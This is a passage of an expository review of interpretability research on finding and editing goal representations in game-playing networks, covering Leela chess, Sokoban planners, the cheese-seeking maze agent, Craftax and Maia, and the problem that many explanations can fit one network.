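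To find out what, they measured how much the choice of move at each layer favours a chess concept $c$, such as king safety:

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $s$ is the current position, and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Suppose a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that reduces it by 50. The sum is $0.6\times20-0.4\times50=-8$, so on average the layer's moves make the king less safe. Sandmann and colleagues took the concept scores from Stockfish 8 and found that early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while later layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

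To test whether this shift causes the failures, they steered T82 at layer 13, the second-to-last layer, to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. T82 then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 general puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures, but the 71.7% probably overstates how often it is the only cause. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where the lens had found no correct solution for the later layers to discard. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks much more often than ordinary positions do, so any push towards aggressive play could help, whatever caused the original mistake. Sandmann and colleagues also say they have not worked out how the network implements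 the preference.

### When the two heads disagree

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, T82's value head gives the player a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after the policy head's move. A researcher who inferred the goal from the value head might therefore conclude that T82 is trying to win, while one who examined the final layer of the policy might conclude that it is trying to stay safe.

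The conflict is less direct than it seems, because the two heads receive different positions. The policy head chooses a move from the position before the sacrifice. To get the value head's evaluation of each move, Sandmann and colleagues had to play the move and run the network again on the resulting position. This is a one-move search, which can find things that a single pass misses, so we can't assume that T82 had the value head's comparison available when it chose the quiet move.

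The heads can also disagree in the other direction. In the composed problems that p.b. collected, the network often chose the winning move while predicting a win probability well below 50%. So neither head is reliably right when they disagree.

The value head's output plays no part when T82 chooses a move in a single pass, so the value head has no special status under the definition of a represented goal. The definition depends on whatever determines the policy head's output, which in forgotten puzzles includes the preference for safety. But this preference may be a rule of thumb that usually helps the network win and sometimes fails, rather than a goal.

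The four proposed goals don't explain the quiet moves either. T82 passes up a win and often a checkmate. If its goal were only to avoid losing, a safe draw and a forced mate would be equally good. Sandmann and colleagues tested the remaining candidate, "choose the move a search would choose", by running the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles. The correct move received an average of 93.1% of the search's visits and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. T82's training objective would therefore have favoured the correct move if these positions had occurred in training.

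One could add a fifth candidate, "win without taking apparent risks". This would predict the quiet moves better than "win" does, but T82 also plays many correct sacrifices. The final layer discards some winning sacrifices, but it also makes the network much stronger overall. In the tournament between layers, when each policy always played its most probable move, the second-to-last layer's policy had an Elo of 1670 and the final layer's had 2268.

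The preference for safety therefore seems better described as a habit that usually serves winning than as a separate goal. Dennett would probably agree, since the goal of winning predicts most of the network's moves and the exceptions look like errors. A realist should be less confident, because the look-ahead and the preference for safety both affect the move, and no one has found a common standard inside the network for weighing them against each other. T82 may simply add up influences that usually favour good moves.

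The disagreement matters less for the complete engine. Given enough time, the search solves the forgotten puzzles, though more slowly than it would with the second-to-last layer's policy. On puzzles that T82 already solves, the final layer makes the search more efficient.

### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers understand planning in much more detail in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes each box on a grid onto a target square. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without search code or a built-in model of the game. The network keeps a grid of activations that matches the squares of the level. Before each step, it passes this grid through the same three layers three times.

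Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe read only one layer's 32 activations for that square. These probes did far better than probes that received the level itself, so they were not simply computing the answers themselves.

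When Bush and colleagues drew these predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They could watch some routes grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, with the network extending several at once. In one level, the network began with an obvious short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Changing the plans in the activations changed what the agent did.

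Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of this kind builds such routes. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each with one activation per square. They found that 59 of these, which they call path channels, directly represent future movement, so no probe is necessary to read it. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box there will go right.

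The network extends a route with small grids of learned weights, which they call plan extension kernels. Along a single row, the process for a "right" channel looks roughly like this:

$$r_{n+1}(x)=f\big(r_n(x)+k\,r_n(x-1)+k\,r_n(x+1)-b(x)\big),$$

where $r_n(x)$ is the activation on square $x$ after $n$ steps, $k$ is a positive weight, $b(x)$ is large where the route must stop, and $f$ keeps the result within limits. (This is a simplification, since the real network uses several gates and many channels.) Suppose a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 5. The network first activates square 1, next to which the route must begin, and square 4, from which the last push must come. One step later, the activation has spread to squares 2 and 3, and the route is complete. Separate kernels connect channels for different directions, so routes can turn corners.

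The same kernels let the network remove a bad route. If a route runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative. The kernels then spread the negative value back along the route, just as they spread positive values, and the last part of the route disappears, leaving room for an alternative. If two routes for the same box remain, they suppress each other where they conflict, and only the one with the stronger activation persists.

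Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the path channels had stored from one step to the next. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. They also changed the activations for box and agent movement to make the agent choose a different action, which worked 88.1% of the time. Strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4 helped the network, which had trained only on 10×10 levels, maintain longer routes and solve a 40×40 level.

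### How the Sokoban network evaluates its plans

Taufeeque and colleagues say the path channels also resemble a value function. Like the $Q$ values of the Bellman equation, the channels' activations indicate how good it would be to take a particular action in a particular place. Targets create positive values and obstacles create negative ones. The kernels spread both along a route, and the network chooses the route with the higher activation.

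But these values don't match the reward from training. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route to the same target should have a lower value. The path channels don't record this penalty. The network still tends to choose shorter routes, because each pass extends a route by only a few squares and the shorter one is usually complete first. If two routes grow from both ends at one square per pass, a route of four squares will be complete before a route of eight and can then suppress the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that timing matters by getting the agent to take the longer of two routes.

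A researcher who looked only at the values would therefore miss the network's consistent preference for short routes. This preference comes from how quickly the process works, and no activation needs to represent it.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The evidence that it forms, rejects and chooses between plans is strong. The team replicated the main findings in four other networks, although 21 channels in the one they studied most remain hard to interpret. It is less clear that the network has a goal that someone could separate from its planning. Its aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie in the weights that start routes at target squares and stop them there, and these weights also help build the plan.

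Even so, someone who didn't know the rules of Sokoban could learn a lot from this network. They could see that its routes end at target squares and that removing an obstacle opens a new route to one. Learning this is easier than in chess, partly because a target is a visible square, whereas no square on a chessboard marks a win. Sokoban also has no opponent, so a plan doesn't have to allow for different replies. Finally, the Sokoban network uses the same three layers repeatedly, while each of T82's 15 layers has its own weights and runs only once per move.

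### From a plan to a goal

In the discussion of his paper, Jenner said he didn't think its results could show that Leela was really trying to win rather than pursuing some other objective that usually leads to winning. He was reasonably optimistic that much more work on Leela might show this.

One reason is the choice of positions. Puzzles with a single winning line are useful for detecting look-ahead because researchers know which future moves to look for. But a network with nearly any plausible goal would favor that line. A network whose goal is to win, to give checkmate or to imitate a search should look for the rook move to h4, so finding that move in its activations doesn't distinguish between these goals.

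Positions like the fortress would be more informative, because different goals favour different plans in them. Cruz's experiments with alternative lines are a start, but both lines were good for the player in the same way. A risky attempt also depends on which reply the opponent chooses. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with one clear reply, because otherwise they would not have known which of the player's later moves to look for.

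The network may also have no representation of its goal to find. Jenner expects that any search inside Leela would be specific to chess and rely on many rules of thumb, so it could work without representing the aim of winning. He thinks Leela is quite unlikely to have the kind of "goal slot" that Wentworth's proposal requires. The Sokoban network shows how a goal could be missing in this way, since its preference for short routes affects which plan it chooses but isn't represented in the plan.

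Predicting a network's behaviour may not always require knowing its goal. One commenter suggested that researchers could read a system's predicted future actions and use them to explain its present action, even if it has no explicit representation of an objective. Jenner agreed that this might make explicit goals less important. But he noted that Leela's look-ahead was much less common in random positions than in the puzzles, and that much of its strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. Researchers may find no plan to read in those positions.

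## Locating a goal representation and changing it

A researcher who finds no plan in a network can still look for the goal itself and try to change it. To test whether an internal variable represents the goal, they can change its value. If it does, the network should pursue a different goal about as skilfully as it pursued the old one, rather than just perform worse.

Psychologists use a related test on animals. A rat that runs to the same corner of a maze every day may have the goal of reaching the water there, or it may only have a habit. Experimenters move the water, and if the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence of a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour. With a network, researchers can change the goal representation instead of the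 maze.

### Cheese or the top-right corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to locate and change a goal representation in a network that Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers and takes an image of the maze as input. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. This is a case of goal misgeneralization.

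The network's choice between the cheese and the corner can be partly predicted from distances in the maze. In many mazes, the routes to the two begin together and then separate at what Mini and colleagues call a decision square. They collected about 5,000 such mazes and predicted the choice from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the path through the maze from the decision square to the cheese. The network was less likely to go to the cheese when these distances were longer. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the network would reach the cheese. Most of the improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

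Straight-line distance to the cheese also seemed to matter, even after allowing for the number of steps. This would be odd in an agent simply trying to collect cheese quickly, because it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby partly triggers the network's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is modest, because leaving out straight-line distance lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point.

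They then looked at the network's activations about halfway through, which form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. By inspecting pictures of these grids, they found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. The network's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

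The channels therefore affect the network's choice mainly through the location of the cheese, but the 11% suggests that they also carry other information. The difference was smaller in a further test that averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square. The average change was 1.26% for random cheese locations and 0.88% for matching ones. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than we would expect if the channels represented only the location of the cheese.

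In one experiment, the researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768. They picked a part of the maze and set its activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. The network then often went there instead of to the real cheese. It still followed corridors and avoided dead ends, so the change had redirected the network without damaging its ability to navigate.

The control was only partial. To measure it, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and tried to send the network to every square in turn. For a direct route of $n$ steps, they calculated

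$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the correct moves $a_i$. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures sound higher than they are. An agent that takes each correct step with a probability of 0.695 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong turn only about 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive by a longer route.

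Putting real cheese on the chosen square steered the network there better than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The network was hardest to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner, but the edits made it more likely to reach a square at every distance from that route.

### Where the cheese is and whether to go there

The edit to channel 55 may change only the network's representation of where the cheese is, while the tendency to go to cheese lies elsewhere in the network. Similarly, someone who is wrongly told that their favourite café has moved will walk to the new address because their belief about its location has changed, even though their goal is the same.

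To separate the two, imagine that the network's attraction to the cheese has the strength

$$A = w\,f(x),$$

where $x$ is the represented location of the cheese, $f$ is smaller for locations that are far away or far from the corner, and $w$ is how much the network favours cheese in general. (This is a simplification, not a formula that anyone has found in the network.) Changing $x$ would send the network to a different place. Changing $w$ would alter how often it went to cheese at all, wherever the cheese was.

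The edits behave like changes to $x$. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the network went to the cheese's location in that maze. When the cheese in the source maze was far from the corner, the network ignored its location, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The network's rule for deciding whether to pursue cheese seems to have stayed the same.

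They also made what looked like a change to $w$. They recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese, subtracted the activations for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the network was running made it much less likely to move towards the cheese at decision squares. In an appendix, they show that the effect is often the same as hiding the cheese, so the subtraction may not have removed the network's desire for cheese. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original location, whereas a general loss of interest in cheese should not depend on where the cheese is.

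The two interventions had different effects in a few mazes, so hiding the cheese doesn't fully explain the results. Adding the cheese vector also didn't change how often the network sought cheese.

A second vector came closer to changing a preference. The researchers altered a maze so that a path reached further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector drew the network towards the corner, although subtracting it did not keep the network away. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network represents the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. But the two mazes differ in whether a path exists, so the vector could equally represent an open route. Their explanation would be more convincing if the vector had come from two situations with identical routes and different preferences.

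Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. Abel and Ho explain why combining goals is different from combining behaviours. Suppose a rat knows how to collect a large cheese and a small blue one, and also how to collect the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging its two routes might take it straight to the large cheese, past both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would work out a new route through all three. Ignoring the cheese and going to the corner requires no new route, so the network's behaviour in the experiment could come from either combined goals or two separate effects on behaviour.

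The distinction is easier to study in an agent that receives its goal as part of its input. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that one such agent moved towards places whose internal representation resembled that of its goal, even when a shorter path to the goal was available. When the researchers made a patch of the environment match the goal's representation, the agent often detoured through it on the way to the real goal. This is good evidence that the comparison between a place and the goal guides the agent. The agent can make this comparison because it represents the two separately. T82 receives a position but isn't told what to achieve, so nothing in its design provides a separate goal to compare positions with.

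### Goals in the activations or in the weights

Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, offers more possible goals than a maze. Players have to stay alive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. *Searching for Goals*, by Bush and colleagues, investigated a transformer with about 5 million weights that had played the game for a billion steps. The researchers hoped the game would encourage long-term reasoning that they could redirect, as in Wentworth's proposal to retarget a search.

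The researchers first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations. Linear probes predicted several candidate goals accurately, but probes that received only the agent's observations did about as well. An agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what it should do next. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals. The researchers conclude that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

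The success of the simpler probes only weakly supports that conclusion. An agent could work out a goal from its observations, store the result and use it, and the goal would still be easy to predict from the observations. The failure of steering is stronger evidence, but a direction that helps predict a goal may not be the one the agent uses, so a goal representation could exist elsewhere in the activations.

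The researchers then looked for "goal weights", which evaluate actions by how well they serve a particular goal. They trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured its reward over 1,000 episodes.

Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to do the new task as well as the retrained agent did. Depending on which weights were copied, the agent hunted cows, crafted torches or built bridges across water. Copying the weights clearly redirected competent behaviour, and did so more completely than in the maze.

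It is weaker evidence about what the original agent was pursuing. The copied values came from training on the new reward, so they show how to give the agent a goal, not which goal it already had. If altering a few thousand weights made T82 exchange queens whenever possible, that would not show that T82 had been trying to do so before the change.

The researchers think they probably strengthened immediate associations, which they call "goal-conditioned reflexes", rather than giving a planner a new target. For example, extra training on coal might strengthen whatever already makes the agent mine coal when it sees some. The agent seems to have separate sets of weights for different goals, not one set that could hold any goal. Most of the new rewards were for tasks that ordinary Craftax already rewards, and the rest were for actions useful for exploring. So it is unclear whether the method could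 give the agent an unfamiliar goal.

An earlier proposal for finding the objective of a small agent was to train it on one reward and then on another. By the second round, the agent already understands its environment, so the weights that change most might hold its objective. This assumes that the agent chooses actions using its knowledge and a separate objective. If training has built the behaviour directly into the weights, a new reward will change the behaviour itself, and the changed weights won't reveal an objective. An attempt to reverse the change and produce the opposite inclination also failed, perhaps because the relation between weights and objectives isn't linear.

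A more careful version would retrain many copies of the agent on very different rewards and average the changes, so that changes unrelated to the objective tend to cancel out. The Craftax results suggest this may not work, because if each goal has its own set of weights, averaging might remove the changes the researcher wants to find.

### Skill in chess networks that imitate people

In chess, the clearest example of an internal variable that researchers have found and changed is a network's estimate of a player's skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained Chess-GPT to predict the next character in the written move lists of 16 million human games. The lists didn't include the players' ratings, but a player's earlier moves reveal something about their strength, which helps to predict their later moves.

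A linear probe on the larger of two versions classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a network with random weights. To change this variable, Karvonen computed a skill vector by taking the average activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average activations over 2,000 games between weak players. He then added this vector to the network's activations, or subtracted it, while the network played 5,000 games against Stockfish at its weakest level. In the table, a draw counts as half a win.

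| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Adding the vector may have helped so much after random moves because it restored some of the skill that the network hadn't been using. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players, so the network was probably predicting the bad moves that such players would make next. There was less skill to restore in normal games because, as Karvonen points out, the average player in the training data was already stronger than the network at its best.

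Over 98% of the network's moves were still legal after the vector was subtracted, so the subtraction did not merely damage the network. It also probably didn't give the network the goal of losing, because the vector compares strong players with weak ones, and nearly all of both were presumably trying to win. The change in skill could still mean either that the network lost some of its ability or that it kept the ability and used it to imitate a weaker player.

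In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities on Maia-2, a predecessor of Maia-3 that also takes the players' ratings as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when the ratings are low and finds the best move when they are high. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, at each of 11 rating levels. The probes' average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point between levels. Probes trained at one level also worked well at the others.

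The network therefore represents a threat to its queen even when it ignores the threat. To test whether it could act on this information, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which converts the final activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest rating level, the network then chose the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%. When they trained the last layer only on activations from the highest rating level and applied it to the lowest, the network still chose the best move in 80.0% of positions.

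This is strong evidence that the activations at low ratings contain enough information to find much better moves. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because a last layer trained only on positions with a threatened queen can learn to favour queen moves. These specialised layers often did worse than the original when the position involved a different concept. In another experiment, the researchers strengthened features related to the relevant concept without changing the weights. The share of best moves rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features. The 172 concepts describe only the current board, so a low rating might still reduce the network's ability to look ahead.

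Findings from Maia-3 make that possibility worth taking seriously. Maia-3 represents a rating $k$ as a mixture of two learned vectors:

$$e_k=\gamma\,e_{\text{weak}}+(1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{5000-k}{5000}.$$

Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 therefore reduces the share of the weak vector from 86% to 50%. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn at 19 ratings and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The chosen moves were forks that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating rose, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers out of 8, depending on the piece.

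For knight forks, one head in an early layer contributed roughly the same amount at every rating, while the contributions of two later heads grew fourfold to eightfold. Both later heads seem to follow the way knights move. The same shift occurred for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose, so growing confidence doesn't fully explain it. Higher ratings therefore seem to make the network rely more on specialised computations. This is compatible with the results from Maia-2, since a network can represent a threat at every rating but do more with it at higher ones.

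In these networks, skill is best understood as a description of the player whose move the network is predicting. This description affects which abilities the network uses. Skill is more like the location of the cheese in the maze than the goal of reaching it. The location determines which square counts as success, just as the player's skill determines which move counts as a correct prediction for an imitator. Changing either one redirects the network without changing its more general task.

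It can be hard to tell whether a change has redirected a network or damaged it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the first Maia networks, found that adding a tree search tended to make their predictions of human moves worse, although search is crucial to AlphaZero's strength. Whether the search counts as an improvement or as damage therefore depends on whether Maia is assumed to be trying to win or to predict people. A researcher has to measure performance on several candidate goals to see whether a change has made a network worse at one and better at another.

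### Mistaken beliefs and different goals

To tell a poor choice from an unusual goal, we need to know how the network represented the situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model. They gave it a text version of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls. Each mistake could mean that the model was not trying to reach the goal, or that it represented the grid incorrectly.

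The researchers trained a small nonlinear probe to predict from the model's activations whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The resulting grid, which they call a cognitive map, was correct for about 70% of squares. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, but was less reliable about walls. The researchers then calculated the best moves on this map. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map.

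These moves are consistent with the model trying to reach the goal but having misplaced something, but some of the agreement could be due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lie on equally short routes, so even a random move has a good chance of being correct according to an inaccurate map. This may help explain why the figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and only 37.4% in the most maze-like ones.

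The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the decoded map, which suggests that the probe introduced errors. Arghal and colleagues improved the match by allowing several possible locations for the agent and the goal, but each extra location makes it easier for a move to count as correct. It is also unclear whether the map causes the model's choices. When they patched in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in another place, the choices changed only if they patched every layer at once.

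A separate experiment found behaviour that may reflect a second goal. The researchers placed a key in some grids that had no door, so collecting it was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It might have a weak preference for keys, or it might mistakenly expect the key to be useful. The decoded maps can't distinguish between these explanations, because the probe had no category for keys and a map doesn't show what the model expects an object to do.

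A similar test for the choice between the fortress and the gamble would depend on decoding the network's forecasts, which are harder to check than the contents of a square. An error in the probe could make a network that underestimates the gamble look like one that values draws.

### Why checkmate has no location

In a maze, the goal is a place. A convolutional network processes the maze as a grid, so an activation at one point on the grid can mark the target, and a researcher can see it in a picture and move it. The target squares in Sokoban are equally visible. Abel and Ho note that classical planning programs instead define a goal as a predicate, a condition that each state of the world either meets or fails. Reaching the cheese is the simple predicate that two locations are the same:

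$$\text{agent}(s)=\text{cheese}(s).$$

Checkmate is a much more complicated condition:

$$\text{attacked}(s)\ \wedge\ \forall m\;\;\text{attacked}(s_m).$$

Here $\text{attacked}(s)$ means that the king of the side to move is under attack in position $s$. $m$ ranges over every move this side could make if players were allowed to leave their king under attack, and $s_m$ is the position after $m$. In words, the king is under attack and no move would change that.

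The earlier rook ending shows that checkmate has little to do with location. With White's king on g6 and Black's king on h8, a white rook gives mate on any of the six squares from a8 to f8. If White's king is on e6 instead, none of these is mate, because Black's king can escape. With White's king back on g6 but a black bishop on b7, the rook on a8 doesn't give mate, because the bishop can take it. Mates with other pieces elsewhere on the board may share no occupied square with this one. No single square marks the goal in all of them, so there is no counterpart to moving the high activation in channel 55.

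A chess network could still compress this condition into a single variable that responds to every kind of mate. Researchers would have to find it by testing many positions, since its place on the board would give no clue. The network may instead recognise different kinds of mate in different ways. Litman measured how much further the heads important for a puzzle's solution moved into deeper layers as the rating rose than the heads important for the best other move. The difference was 0.30 layers for smothered mates, in which a knight gives mate, and between 0.10 and 0.15 for ordinary mates in one, two or three moves. This suggests that the network handles some mates differently, though a later layer could still contain a common variable.

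If researchers found such a variable, they could activate it for a line of play that doesn't end in mate. If the network then chose that line, it would resemble the maze network after the edit to channel 55, because it would have a false belief about where the line leads. To change the network's goal, researchers would have to leave its recognition of mate intact and reverse the effect of that recognition on its choice of move. The network should then avoid giving mate and, if it is competent at its new goal, try to force the opponent to checkmate it.

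T82 may be unable to lose skilfully even if researchers make the right change. Its training did little to teach it how to force an opponent to win, and many of its habits would work against the new goal. The edited network might therefore lose clumsily or play badly. Skilful losing would be strong evidence that the researchers had found a representation of the goal. If the network played clumsily, they couldn't tell whether they had changed the wrong variable or the network lacked the skill.

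## Checking whether an inferred goal is correct

Suppose researchers find a variable in T82 that seems to encode the value of checkmate, reverse its effect, and see the network lose skilfully. Their explanation would have passed a demanding test, but a different explanation might have passed it too, just as many reward functions fit the same moves. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

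### How many explanations fit one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a network small enough to examine completely. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR. Between the inputs and the output are two layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logical steps, for example

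$$(A\lor B)\land\lnot(A\land B)\qquad\text{or}\qquad(A\land\lnot B)\lor(B\land\lnot A),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". To explain the network, a researcher has to work out which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

One common strategy is to find a circuit and interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logical steps that were consistent with each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

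The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could carry out its steps. Researchers test a match by patching those neurons and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 matches that passed the test perfectly. Each algorithm had at least one, so the test ruled out neither.

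The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had only one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

XOR may be an unusually bad case, because an explanation only has to fit four possible inputs (apart from some added noise). When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, at least up to four. A chess network has to handle a huge variety of positions, which should rule out many more explanations. But the problem also occurs outside logic puzzles. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

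Many of these explanations also differ in ways that don't matter for inferring a goal. Two researchers could disagree about which layer of T82 estimates the chance of a draw and still agree about how much T82 values a draw. Inferring the goal is harder when one researcher reads a variable as "this move wins", another reads it as "a search would choose this move", and both correctly predict the effect of every intervention tried so far.

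Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that having several explanations is harmless if they all help people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for goals too, but only if the predictions cover positions where the proposed goals favour different moves.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that the second strategy can become too permissive to mean anything. Suppose a researcher thinks T82 estimates the chances of each result for every move, computes $w+td$, and chooses the move with the highest total. These estimates may be spread over many activations, so the researcher looks for a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that converts the activations into separate variables. They then take one variable from another position and convert everything back:

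$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}\,[\phi(h_1),\phi(h_2)]\big).$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations for the two positions, and "swap" replaces the chosen variable's value in $h_1$ with its value in $h_2$. The match is good if the network's output usually changes as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as chess positions are. It also assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

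This result is possible because, if a layer preserves all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and produce activations that give the required answer. The algorithm is then in $\phi$ rather than in the network. A powerful probe can mislead researchers in the same way.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". With a flexible $\phi$, a simple algorithm for this task perfectly matched models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task.

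So a researcher with a flexible enough map could probably find both "win" and "avoid losing" inside T82 if they tested the map only on positions where both goals favour the same move.

### Simplicity and new inputs

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues restricted $\phi$ to linear functions, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance. This suggests a good linear match reflects something the network has learned.

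The restriction has drawbacks, however. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps, and these maps sometimes did better than the model itself, so even linear maps may do some of the computation attributed to the model. A simple map can also miss information that the model contains, as the linear probes for disc colour did on Othello-GPT. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simplicity didn't always leave a single explanation of their networks, and they question whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

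Testing on new inputs is another remedy. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on sentences with some names, the match was poor on sentences with other names, because the map had learned something about the original names rather than a general procedure. But flexible maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to differ in a way that could expose the error.

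In chess, checking an inferred goal means testing the explanation on positions unlike the ones that suggested it. Someone who studied only the puzzles T82 solves might conclude that it plays the winning lines it finds. The forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected would show that it often doesn't.

A failure on new inputs can have several causes. Lomasov and colleagues found that, for several concepts, probes trained only on Chess960 were even less accurate on Chess960 than probes trained on ordinary chess, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the low accuracy. The Chess960 probes may also have had too few examples to learn from.

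### Networks whose goals are known

Games allow a more direct check. Researchers can train networks with different goals, then ask an analyst who hasn't been told the goals to identify each network's goal. If the analyst succeeds, there is some reason to trust the same methods on a network whose goal nobody knows.

Some suitable networks already exist. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero on ordinary chess and nine variants, from scratch with the same settings each time. Most variants change how the pieces move. For example, one forbids castling and another lets players capture their own pieces. An analyst could recognise these variants from the moves a network considers, without learning anything about its goal.

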